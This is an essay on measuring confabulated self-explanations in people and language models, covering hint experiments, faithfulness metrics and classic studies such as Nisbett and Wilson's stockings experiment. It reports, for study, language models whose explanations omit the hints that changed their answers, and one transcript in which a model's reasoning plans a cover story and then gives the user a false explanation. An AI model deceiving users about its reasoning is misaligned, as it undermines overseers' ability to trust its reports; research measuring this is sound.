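# Measuring confabulation against ground truth in humans and in neural networks

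## Confabulated explanations and the two ways of checking them

Confabulation means giving a false account while believing it. The account is often about the speaker's own behaviour, as when a person sincerely explains a choice with a reason that played no part in it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be just as wrong when asked to explain their answers. Researchers have tried to measure how often this happens in people and in models, which requires finding out what actually caused the behaviour. The methods for doing so differ greatly between brains and programs.

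The essay *Confabulation* describes an adviser to a hiring panel who recommends Tim over Arya for a job. When the panel asks why, the adviser says that Tim is more confident and has more relevant experience. But Arya matches him on both. Negative associations with Arya's ethnicity and appearance tipped the decision, and the adviser never noticed them.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, ran a comparable test on four language models. The models answered multiple-choice questions that opened with an added sentence claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, the sentence raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22 percent. Eftekharizadeh then asked each model why it had chosen its answer. In three of the four models, at most 1.8 percent of the explanations credited the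 expert; in the fourth, 6.4 percent did.

Reading an explanation like the adviser's is not enough to tell that it is false, because confidence and experience are good reasons to hire someone. The story of Tim and Arya is a thought experiment, so the true cause is stipulated. Eftekharizadeh planted the cause and measured its effect by running every question twice, with the expert's opinion and without it. Someone on a real hiring panel cannot stipulate the cause or measure its effect this way.

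A model's candour is also a poor guide to how it reached a judgement. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to judge which answer came from a teenager, then told them the truth and asked them to explain their reasoning. One model used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other, and its judgements also followed the stereotype most closely. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the judgement, which goes slightly further than the result supports. A model that follows a stereotype and then cites stereotyping may have described itself correctly. The experimenters knew who wrote the answer, but they didn't know what produced the model's guess.

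### What counts as confabulation, and what else goes by the name

A self-explanation is a statement by a person or a model about why or how they gave an answer or made a choice. To compare people and models, we define a confabulation as a false self-explanation given without intent to deceive and without awareness that it is false.

Doctors use the word differently. StatPearls, a medical reference work, describes confabulation as a disorder in which a patient produces a false memory and believes it, hence the nickname "honest lying". Most reports concern Korsakoff syndrome, which leaves patients unable to form new memories, but doctors also see confabulation in Alzheimer's disease, after brain injury and occasionally in healthy people. A patient asked to name the forty-fourth president of the United States might give a wrong name instead of saying "I don't know". The patient is wrong about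 the world or the past, and is not explaining a choice of their own. The two senses overlap in some conditions, such as when split-brain patients explain actions whose cause the speaking half of the brain never saw.

Philosophers have tried to cover both with one definition. According to a review of William Hirstein's book *Brain Fiction*, he defines confabulation as a continual tendency to make ill-grounded claims without knowing that they are ill-grounded, when one ought to know. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) applies the idea of ill-grounded explanation to people who explain their everyday attitudes and choices while unaware of the information that would make the explanation accurate. She adds that such people need not be wrong about their own minds in general. The adviser, for example, really does prefer Tim but is mistaken about why.

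Defining confabulations as "ill-grounded" explanations covers more cases than defining them as "false" ones, since a badly founded explanation can be true by luck. The narrower definition makes confabulations easier to count, because an investigator can check whether an explanation is true against evidence without first deciding what the speaker was justified in believing.

In writing about AI, "confabulation" usually refers to factual mistakes. *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation* (Šardi and Repovš, 2025) uses the word for false memories in people and for coherent but inaccurate answers from language models. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives it a more technical meaning, based on a small classifier, called a probe, trained to predict from a model's internal state whether an answer is correct. The paper uses "confabulation" for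 cases where the model answers wrongly and the probe's prediction is uncertain, and "deception" for cases where the model is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. Neither category concerns a model's explanation of its own behaviour. A model that gives the wrong capital of Australia has made a factual error, but it confabulates in the sense used here only if it also gives a false account of how it arrived at the answer.

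A false explanation could also be a lie. If the adviser had known about the bias and hidden it, the words to the panel could have been exactly the same, and a test that compares the words with the true cause would flag both cases. Unlike liars, patients who confabulate believe their explanations, as *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) stresses. The paper suggests only a "structural analog" in language models, namely plausible explanations with no connection to the actual causes. This caution seems right, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to be aware that its explanation is false. Liu and colleagues disclaim any view about intentions even for the pattern they label deception. Experiments on models can often establish that an explanation is false, but they provide much weaker evidence about whether it is an honest mistake.

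### What happens inside a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. It takes in a passage split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then picks a token, often with some randomness, adds it to the passage and runs the prediction again. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these steps.

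The prediction comes from a neural network, a long series of calculations arranged in layers. Training sets the network's weights, which in ordinary use stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from its weights and the input text, so they change with every input. In Liu and colleagues' notation, the model maps the text so far, x₍<i₎, to an internal representation h(x₍<i₎) and uses it to compute p(xᵢ | x₍<i₎), the probability of each possible next token. In their example, the model was asked whether Sting is a police officer. It gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while the probe, which worked from the activations, gave "yes" only a 0.1 chance of being correct.

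Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the chain of thought can affect the answer, though it may omit other influences on the answer. An explanation that a user requests afterwards comes too late to affect the answer. Eftekharizadeh describes it as a separate computation that starts from the answer already given and is not guaranteed to draw on whatever produced that answer. The relevant information may well still be in the weights and activations, but the model could also construct a plausible story from the answer alone, much as an outside observer could.

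An experimenter can edit a chain of thought halfway through and see whether the answer changes. This test doesn't work on an explanation that came after the answer, because editing it can't show how the answer arose.

### Faithful and grounded explanations

To score a self-explanation, an investigator needs ground truth, meaning the best independent evidence of what caused the behaviour. An explanation is faithful if it matches the process or influence that produced the behaviour.

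Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, show how to measure this. They trained a model to make choices on behalf of fictitious characters, such as picking washing machines for Gregor Samsa. Each character had its own weights on five attributes, such as noise and price. The researchers drew the weights at random so that the model could not guess them from common sense, and the training examples included only the choices, not the weights. They then estimated from the model's choices how heavily it actually weighed each attribute. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to report those weights on a scale from −100 to 100. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the estimated and reported weights.

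Early in training, the model's choices already followed the intended weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its faithfulness was only about 0.25. Later in training, the correlation had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Faithfulness here is a matter of degree, and a system can be good at a task long before it can describe well how it does it.

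An explanation may match the process it describes without being grounded in it. It is grounded if that process produced it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, states this condition as a counterfactual: if the internal state had been different, the description would have changed accordingly.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, give a human example of an explanation that is faithful but not grounded. Someone who has read a popular psychology book may say "I was probably using the availability heuristic," meaning that they judged how common something is by how easily examples came to mind. They may be right, because most people use this heuristic. But their statement comes from the book, and they would have said the same thing even if they hadn't used the heuristic.

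Atkinson and colleagues call a model in this position a "correct confabulator". Under the narrower definition it does not confabulate, because what it reports is true, but it makes a high score harder to interpret. A subject who always gives the textbook reason will seem excellent at introspection wherever that reason applies, and will fail on the unusual cases where an introspective report would have been most useful.

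### What an investigator can do with a person and with a model

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that neither people nor models display their inner states to an observer. For people, most of the evidence about what causes their judgements comes from behaviour. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and explain them using context and general beliefs about how decisions work. Their evidence came largely from comparing groups or from patterns across many people, such as shoppers' tendency to favour whichever stockings lay furthest to the right.

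Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected the following year. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises their argument that the evidence compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, and so could not establish what any particular person could or could not access. A group result can show that position changed some of the choices, but not which ones. To find out, an investigator would want to send each shopper back to the same table with the stockings in a different order and no memory of the first visit, which is impossible with people.

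Brain recordings provide only a limited check on people's explanations. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the obstacles: neuroscientists can record from only some neurons and for a limited number of stimuli, probes cannot stay in place indefinitely, human subjects leave, and neurons change. The author studies artificial networks and disclaims any real knowledge of neuroscience, but these limits are not controversial.

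Almost all of this is easier with an artificial network. According to the same essay, a researcher can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as desired, read off the strength of every connection, switch a neuron off or force it to a chosen value, and give colleagues an identical network to study. Anyone can also rerun a model on the same question with one word changed, and the model has no memory of the earlier run. Lindsey creates a known cause by adding the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's activations, then asks the model what it notices.

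Song and colleagues used this access to compare what models report with what they do. They asked 21 models which sentence was better English in pairs that differed in a single grammatical feature. They also computed each model's preference directly as log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), the difference between the log probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Both methods picked the grammatical sentence well above chance, but their answers agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Linguists have no comparable readout for human speakers and study their grammatical knowledge largely by asking them. The probabilities provide ground truth about which sentence a model favours, but not about why it favours that sentence.

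This access is unavailable for most commercial models because companies withhold the weights, so Song and colleagues studied only models with public weights. Even with access, it is hard to tell how a network produced its explanation. Suppose an expert's opinion changes a model's answer, but the model's explanation doesn't mention the expert. Eftekharizadeh points out that the computation behind the explanation may never have used the opinion, or may have used it without naming it, and the transcript looks the same either way. Finding signs of the opinion in the activations would not show which happened, since a network can carry information that has no effect on what it writes. Researchers have traced some computations in enough detail to show that a model misdescribed how it adds two numbers, but such traces are partial. Atkinson and colleagues add that an internal measure can be validated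 only in a setting where the truth is already known, which in practice means a small and artificial one.

Investigators have far more ways to confirm that an explanation is false when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person, and this affects any published rate of confabulation. In an invented example, people and models both confabulate in 40 of every 100 explanations. If tests catch 36 of those 40 for models and 10 for people, and never flag a true explanation by mistake, the measured rates will be 36 percent for models and 10 percent for people. Real tests also raise false alarms, which can shift the comparison in either direction. When one study reports a higher rate for models than another reports for people, the gap may partly reflect the different means of checking.

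## Deciding what counts as a confabulation before counting

Even investigators who always knew the true cause of an answer could report very different confabulation rates from the same data, because they would have to choose which explanations to count as confabulated and which to include in the total.

Four defensible rules for counting confabulations can give four different rates for the same set of explanations. Suppose a language model has answered 100 questions, each containing a hint that changed its answer, and is then asked to explain each answer. It names the hint in 40 explanations, gives a different, specific reason in 25, gives a vague reason such as "I weighed several factors" in 25, and says "I don't know" in 10.

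| What counts as a confabulation | Number | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reply that doesn't name the hint | 60 | 100 replies | 60% |
| The same, leaving out "I don't know" | 50 | 90 replies that offer a reason | 56% |
| A different, specific reason | 25 | 65 specific replies | 38% |
| A different, specific reason | 25 | 100 replies | 25% |

"I don't know" is not a false explanation, so it isn't a confabulation as defined here. Whether to include it in the denominator depends on how the rate will be used. Someone who says "I don't know" 90 times and gives a false reason 10 times has confabulated in 10 percent of all replies, but in 100 percent of the replies that offered a reason. The second figure is the relevant one for a listener who has just heard one of those reasons.

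Vague replies are harder to classify, because "I weighed several factors" may well be true. Counting them as confabulations penalises caution, but a model can benefit from being evasive if they are ignored. If the model replaced its 25 specific false reasons with vague ones, the bottom two rates would fall to zero while the top one stayed at 60 percent.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, sorted explanations in much the same way. They inserted a sentence into a model's chain of thought telling it to leave an obvious item off a list, such as Einstein from the greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then asked the model, "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" and classified each reply as disclosing the inserted reason, fabricating another or evading the question. Three people who sorted 500 replies agreed closely (κ = 0.87),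 but a language model graded the full set.

The main results give only the share of replies that disclosed the inserted reason. The three models disclosed it in 1.0, 5.1 and 17.9 percent of replies when the reason was hatred of humans, and in 14.2, 35.3 and 70.9 percent when the reasons were milder. Subtracting these figures from 100 gives a nondisclosure rate that, like the 60 percent figure, combines fabrications and evasions.

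### Leaving out a cause and asserting a false one

A person who asks "Why did you choose that?" usually wants the main reason, not everything that had an effect. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make a similar point about chains of thought in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They gave models questions with hints, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and examined only the answers that switched to the hinted option. In three small models, at least 80 percent of the chains of thought didn't mention the hint. They argue that many of these were incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short text can't include every influence.

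Their experiments support this less strongly than the argument does. In one, they replaced the chain of thought with three dots and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed. In some settings, more than half of the chains that had omitted the hint passed this test. Passing shows only that the chain affected the answer, which it could do while misdescribing the cause.

They also sampled many chains of thought per question. For one model, the probability that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor was close to 90 percent. But more attempts can only raise this probability. A model that mentioned the professor 13 percent of the time would reach 89 percent in 16 independent attempts, and a user normally sees one. Sampling more shows that the model can mention the professor, but it doesn't make the model's typical explanation more complete. When the hint was in metadata or in marks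 beside the options, extra attempts barely raised the small models' chance of mentioning it.

How much an omission proves depends on the question. "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" asks for exactly the reason Hao and colleagues inserted, so leaving it out is more telling than it would be after a general request. An investigator could ask more directly, "Did the professor's opinion affect your answer?" A "no" would be a false statement, but this wording also encourages a "yes". The investigator would therefore have to ask the same question about unaffected answers, to see how often the model still says "yes".

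An omission also does not show that the model lacks the relevant information. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether an inserted phrase had changed their decision. The correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still struggled to mention the influential phrases in their explanations.

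A different reason can still be true, because a hint might change an answer by drawing attention to a real consideration, which the model then reports. Hao and colleagues therefore counted a reason as fabricated only if it also conflicted with the model's usual behaviour. One of their examples is the claim that Einstein did most of his work before the twentieth century. The models could have used that reason just as easily without the inserted sentence, yet they then listed Einstein more than 99 percent of the time. In the example of 100 explanations, the 25 percent rate is correct only if someone has checked all 25 reasons this way, and any that can't be checked are unresolved.

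A demonstrably false reason might be a lie rather than a confabulation. In one of Hao and colleagues' transcripts, the model's reasoning contains references to its resentment of humanity and a plan for a cover story. The model then gives the user a calm, academic explanation. If we take this reasoning at face value, the explanation is a lie.

### Which explanations go into the total

All 100 answers in the example had changed because of the hint. In real experiments, some hints don't change the answer, and explanations of those answers can't be faulted for leaving the hint out. Hao and colleagues describe their denominator in two ways. In their method, they ask the follow-up question only when the model has left the item off its list, but in their results, they count a follow-up for every answer with an inserted sentence.

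The difference could be large. Under the milder hints, DeepSeek-R1 kept the item on its list 43.6 percent of the time. If the reported disclosure rate of 35.3 percent includes those answers, and every disclosure came from an answer that left the item out, the rate among answers that left it out was about 63 percent. For the hateful hints, the same correction raises the rate only from 5.1 to about 7 percent.

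The investigator must also decide whether to count explanations or people. Suppose ten people each explain ten choices, and 60 of the 100 explanations are false. The share of people who confabulated at least once is 60 percent if six people were always wrong and the other four never were, but 100 percent if everyone was wrong six times. The choice of questions matters similarly for models. Qwen3-235B's disclosure rate of 70.9 percent is an average over questions on which the rate ranged from 16 to 99 percent, so an investigator who reran a single question many times would learn little about the others.

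Some studies report a correlation instead. Atkinson and colleagues' faithfulness score of 0.83, for example, is the correlation between the weights a model reported and the weights it used. It doesn't mean that 17 percent of the reports were false. To get a percentage, someone would have to decide how far a reported weight can be from the true one before it counts as false.

### Why accuracy needs a baseline

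If an investigator scores only the answers that a hint changed, a model can get a perfect score by mentioning everything. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) analyses a test that inserts a word into a question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. A model that repeated the entire question as its explanation would pass every time without indicating which words affected its answer.

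To prevent this, the investigator also has to look at insertions that had no effect. Cheah and colleagues give the example of Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model's first answer is that Jordan did it to be helpful, but after the experimenter inserts "secretly", the answer changes to Jordan wanting to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy. If the answer had stayed the same, a faithful explanation should not credit the word with any influence.

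This gives four possible outcomes:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Word changed the answer** | a | b |
| **Word didn't change the answer** | c | d |

Siegel and colleagues summarise the table with the phi coefficient, a correlation between influence and mention:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Suppose the model mentions the word in 40 of 100 explanations when the word changed the answer, and in 10 of 100 when it didn't. Then φ is 0.35. If the model mentions the word in 40 of 100 explanations in both cases, φ is zero, because mentioning the word is unrelated to whether it changed the answer.

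The coefficient also depends on how often the insertions work, and in practice they rarely do. If the rates of mention stay the same but the number of ineffective insertions rises from 100 to 1,900, φ drops from 0.35 to 0.20. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose another score that doesn't depend on how often the insertions work. It compares the two rates of mention directly, using prompts that ask for shorter or fuller explanations.

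A different approach is to see whether an explanation helps someone predict the subject's other choices. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, warn that people may make these predictions from general knowledge and ignore the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much the explanation added. They asked a model whether, for instance, a patient had heart disease, and had five other models predict its answer for a similar patient. Each predictor did this with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

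gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An improvement from 70 to 79 percent accuracy would be a gain of 30 percent, because it is 9 of the 30 points by which accuracy could have risen. The 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested had gains of 11 to 37 percent.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so an explainer with no access to the original model's internal process provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. An explanation can be useful for prediction largely because it states what any competent reader would infer from the answer.

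### Choosing a level of description

Someone who adds 38 and 47 might say, "I added the units, carried the one and added the tens." This can be a true account of their strategy even though it contains nothing about neurons. If they also claimed that the brain stores digits in columns, they would probably be wrong about the mechanism but still right about the strategy.

Investigators rarely score people's explanations at the level of neurons. If they checked a model's account of addition against its internal features, but a person's only against their written working, they would hold the model to a stricter standard. A fair comparison has to use a level at which both can be tested. Usually this means asking which considerations or features of the situation affected the choice. Investigators can also test the reported steps of a strategy if different strategies would produce visibly different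 behaviour.

An explanation can be shown to fail at this level without examining the network's internals. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. The model stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The stated principle therefore didn't govern both choices, whatever the underlying computation was.

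The level also matters for reports about internal states. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models an impossible data-entry task and had them rate their distress from 1 to 7 at every step. After using a tool described as resetting their "processing state", the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although the task was still impossible. Szeider argues that a faithful report should have stayed the same, but allows that the ratings may have tracked an internal state that the tool's description had changed. The models were rating distress, and a person's distress can ease while their problem remains. The experiment shows that the ratings are unreliable as reports of progress on the task, but not whether they were false as reports of an internal state.

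### Whether current tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. Many of these tests change the input and check whether the answer changes. The authors object that a model can give different answers to the same question, so a new answer may have nothing to do with the edit. The model may also react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma. Deleting words can also leave an unnatural question, or one that the model answers from general knowledge anyway. The paper is an opinion piece with no experiments of its own.

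Random variation in a model's answers limits how well its explanations can predict them, but this limit can be measured. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, random variation capped the possible gain at 77.8 percent, while the model's explanations achieved 35.6 percent. For gemma-3-27B-it, the figures were 91.0 and 34.9 percent. Most of the shortfall therefore came from something other than random variation.

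Sensitivity to trivial edits is a reason to include harmless edits as a control, but it doesn't excuse an explanation that ignores their effect. If a comma reliably changes an answer, the comma is one of the answer's causes, even if it is a poor reason for giving that answer. Similarly, the placement of the stockings affected which pair Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers chose, though it was no better a reason for choosing a pair.

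The objection to unnatural inputs applies to tests that delete or insert words at random. It applies less to Mayne and colleagues' test, which used real records differing in at most two features. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite that study but leave prediction-based tests out of their discussion because, they say, such tests are rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. They also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal to judge explanations by usefulness still requires some test of faithfulness.

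Their criticisms count against drawing conclusions from a single run or a single edit, but they don't show that repeated tests with controls are unsuitable. Prediction also has limits. Mayne and colleagues tested mostly two-way choices based on tables of data, and the average gain ranged from 42.8 percent on diabetes questions to 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas. A gain is also not a confabulation rate. Their closest measure to one is the share of explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer, which was between 5 and 15 percent depending on the model. Some of those explanations may have been faithful to the original answer, with the model answering the second question differently by chance.

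## Inferring the true cause from group experiments in people

Investigators can rarely put someone through the same decision twice, so with people they usually compare groups. They randomly assign people to two versions of a situation that differ in one factor, check whether the groups behave differently, and ask those exposed to the factor whether it influenced them. If the factor changed more choices than people admit, some of the denials must be false.

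### Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, combined a review of earlier research with several small studies of their own. They found their best-known result by accident. Posing as consumer researchers, they tried to test whether a garment's smell affected people's opinion of it. That attempt failed, but they noticed that the garments' position mattered.

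Fifty-two passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no.

The study had no separate control group and didn't need one, because the pairs were identical and, with no effect of position, about 13 people should have chosen each. In a companion study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns and again favoured the one on the right. The stockings study's ratio of almost four to one comes from 52 people, and direct replications by other researchers are hard to find. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) criticises the study in detail without citing one.

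Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments did compare people exposed to a factor with people who weren't. They had 81 students memorise word pairs, some of which were meant to bring a particular word to mind later. A student who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, might be more likely to say "Tide" when naming a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the related word pairs raised the share of students giving the target word from 10 to 20 percent.

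The students explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could recall nearly all of the pairs. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, roughly a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect.

Nisbett and Wilson didn't take this third as a sign of insight. For each target word, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of how many the cue had influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244 percent. At 244 percent, if the estimate is right, at least 144 of every 244 students who reported an influence were wrong. Even 100 percent would not have shown that the reports were correct, because the students who reported an influence might not have been the ones the cue had influenced.

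In four experiments by Wilson and Nisbett (1978), people denied the effects of factors that had substantially changed their responses, and reported large effects from factors that had little or no effect.

### What a group effect reveals about individuals

Suppose 100 people choose from a shelf of drinks, and 30 pick the lemonade. Another 100 people see the same shelf with a poster of a lemon beside it, and 50 pick the lemonade. When an investigator asks these 50 whether the poster influenced them, 10 say yes and 40 say no.

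If the poster put nobody off, about 30 of the 50 would have picked the lemonade anyway, and the poster moved the other 20. The experiment doesn't identify which 20. The 10 people who said yes may all have been among them, or none may have been:

| | Moved by the poster | Would have chosen lemonade anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewest false denials** | 10 say yes, 10 say no | 30 say no |
| **Most false denials** | 20 say no | 10 say yes, 20 say no |

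So between 10 and 20 of the 40 denials are false. That is 50 to 100 percent of the people whose choice the poster changed, but only 20 to 40 percent of the 50 who chose lemonade. In the bottom row, the 10 people who said yes are also wrong, so 30 of the 50 answers are false.

The poster might also put some people off. If it drove away 10 of the 30 who would otherwise have picked the lemonade, it must have attracted 30 others to bring the total to 50, and between 20 and 30 of the denials would be false. Chance also makes the 20-point difference uncertain. With 100 people in each group, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 33 points. If the poster changed only seven people's choices, all seven could be among the ten who said yes, and every denial could be true.

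This difficulty underlies Smith and Miller's objection to evidence from groups, but it affects some experiments more than others. The minimum number of false denials is the number of people moved minus the number who admit an influence, so the uncertainty shrinks as admissions become rarer. In the stockings study, virtually nobody admitted an influence, so nearly everyone moved by the position must have denied it.

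Even there, the study doesn't show how many of the 52 people gave a false answer, because anyone who would have picked the same pair in any position was right to say that position didn't matter. Rerunning a language model largely avoids this problem.

A false denial also doesn't make the person's stated reason false. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that their factors may often have been necessary for a response without being enough to produce it. A student might have needed both the word pair and the brand's fame to say "Tide". "It's the best-known detergent" would then be a true but incomplete explanation, and the student would be wrong only if they denied that the word pair played any part.

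Timing can sometimes link a cause to an individual more closely than a group comparison can. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. The hint is a likely cause in most individual cases because each person had failed to find the solution before seeing it.

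Even under persistent questioning, just under a third of them said the hint had helped. Maier had first shown some people a different hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found to be useless. All of these people credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any role. Their explanations are better candidates for confabulation than the shoppers' because these people named a specific wrong cause.

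### Whether participants know more than observers

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour from shared beliefs about which causes are plausible. If so, an outside observer who has only a description of the situation should identify the causes of that behaviour about as accurately as the participants do.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job application from a would-be counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her excellent academic credentials, and whether it mentioned that she had spilled coffee during the interview or been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether readers expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each factor had affected their ratings. Observers, who never saw the file, estimated how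 such factors would affect their opinion of someone.

| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The observers also estimated the effects on intelligence ratings very accurately, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other judgments, they did about as badly as the readers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer with a general description of the situation.

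This test is useful because it can identify explanations that are faithful without being grounded. It also partly answers another of Smith and Miller's complaints, that Nisbett and Wilson's theory could not be proved wrong. Accuracy alone can never refute the theory if any accurate report can be attributed to a lucky use of common beliefs, but it would be evidence against the theory if participants were consistently more accurate than well-informed observers.

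The experiment is much weaker than its correlations suggest. Each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. If we treat the five factors as a random sample of possible influences, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.11 runs from about −0.86 to 0.90. The averages also hide differences between people, where private knowledge would be most useful. A reader who dislikes clumsiness more than most might know this about herself, but averaging would hide her report. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data and concluded that readers did have some access to the influences on their judgments.

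Agreement between participants and observers does not show that both groups reached their answers in the same way. A participant who read about an applicant might notice that the academic record impressed her, while an observer might give the same answer because he knows that academic records impress people. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that treating this similarity as evidence that participants lack access to their own cognitive processes confounds the test.

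Later studies found that participants can do better than observers. Newell and Shanks cite three from the 1980s and conclude that Nisbett and Wilson's claim that the two groups do equally well was far too strong. Nisbett and Wilson had already allowed for some advantage, since people know their own past reactions and what they were paying attention to. It is harder to settle whether this advantage reflects insight into a mental process or just better information. More recent work tests this by estimating each person's priorities from many choices and comparing the estimates with what that person and others report.

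### What participants thought they were answering

Adair and Spinner's main criticism concerns demand characteristics, the features of an experiment that suggest to participants what the researcher expects. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall. The experimenter then apologised for the poor viewing conditions and asked whether the noise had affected their ratings. Fifty-five percent said it had lowered at least one rating, although the group's ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched in quiet. The apology followed by that question could easily have prompted students to say yes.

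Demand characteristics probably don't explain the whole result. Another group watched the film out of focus and received the same apology, but only 27 percent said that the poor focus had lowered a rating. Something besides the apology must have made people more likely to blame the noise. Nisbett and Wilson don't explain the difference. Their theory could account for it if people find noise a more plausible reason than poor focus for disliking a film, but they didn't test this.

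Social pressure could also lead people to hide an influence. Nisbett and Wilson admit that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A shopper who knew that position mattered but hid it would be lying rather than confabulating. The shoppers' worried glances suggest that they found the question itself absurd, which makes lying less likely.

In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm (1984) raises a different objection through what reads like a parody. Nihm's "ideal conditions" for proving that people lack self-insight are to show each person only one version of a situation, deceive them about the experiment and ask them what the experimenter varied. When they fail, the investigator concludes that they don't understand their own behaviour, though they may only have failed to guess the design of the experiment. Someone who sees the lemonade beside a poster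 has no reason to suspect that other people saw no poster.

This objection applies mainly to open questions such as "Why did you choose that?" Nisbett and Wilson often then named the factor and asked whether it had an effect. Even that question is hard to answer, because people have to judge what they would have done in a situation they never experienced.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the reliability of a report depends on what the person attended to and when they report it. People can usually say what they are thinking as they work through a problem, or what they were thinking moments before. When asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave poor answers because they had never stored the information they were asked for.

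Nisbett and Wilson's most careful statement of their conclusion is compatible with this. They say that whatever introspective access people have does not produce accurate answers to questions asked seconds or minutes after the event. They accept that people might give better reports if they were trained, or if they were interrupted in the middle of a decision.

An experiment by David Lagnado and colleagues, which Newell and Shanks describe, supports the idea that timing matters. Participants learned to predict an outcome from several clues, and after each prediction they rated how much they had relied on each clue. Their ratings correlated strongly with the weights that the researchers calculated from the predictions. Asking for the ratings didn't change how well people performed, so it probably didn't change how they made their predictions. But the task directed people's attention to the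 clues from the start, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no reason to think about position.

### Whether position caused the choice

Newell and Shanks give four criteria for a test of whether someone is aware of an influence. The stockings study does well on some of them and badly on others:

| Criterion | What the test requires | The stockings study |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Reports unaffected by things that didn't affect the choice, such as embarrassment | Doubtful, since people may have feared looking foolish |
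| Relevance | Questions only about information relevant to the choice | Disputed |
| Immediacy | Questions during the choice or as soon as possible afterwards | Met, since the interviewer asked straight away |
| Sensitivity | The same cues available for the report as for the choice | Probably met, if the stockings were still in view |

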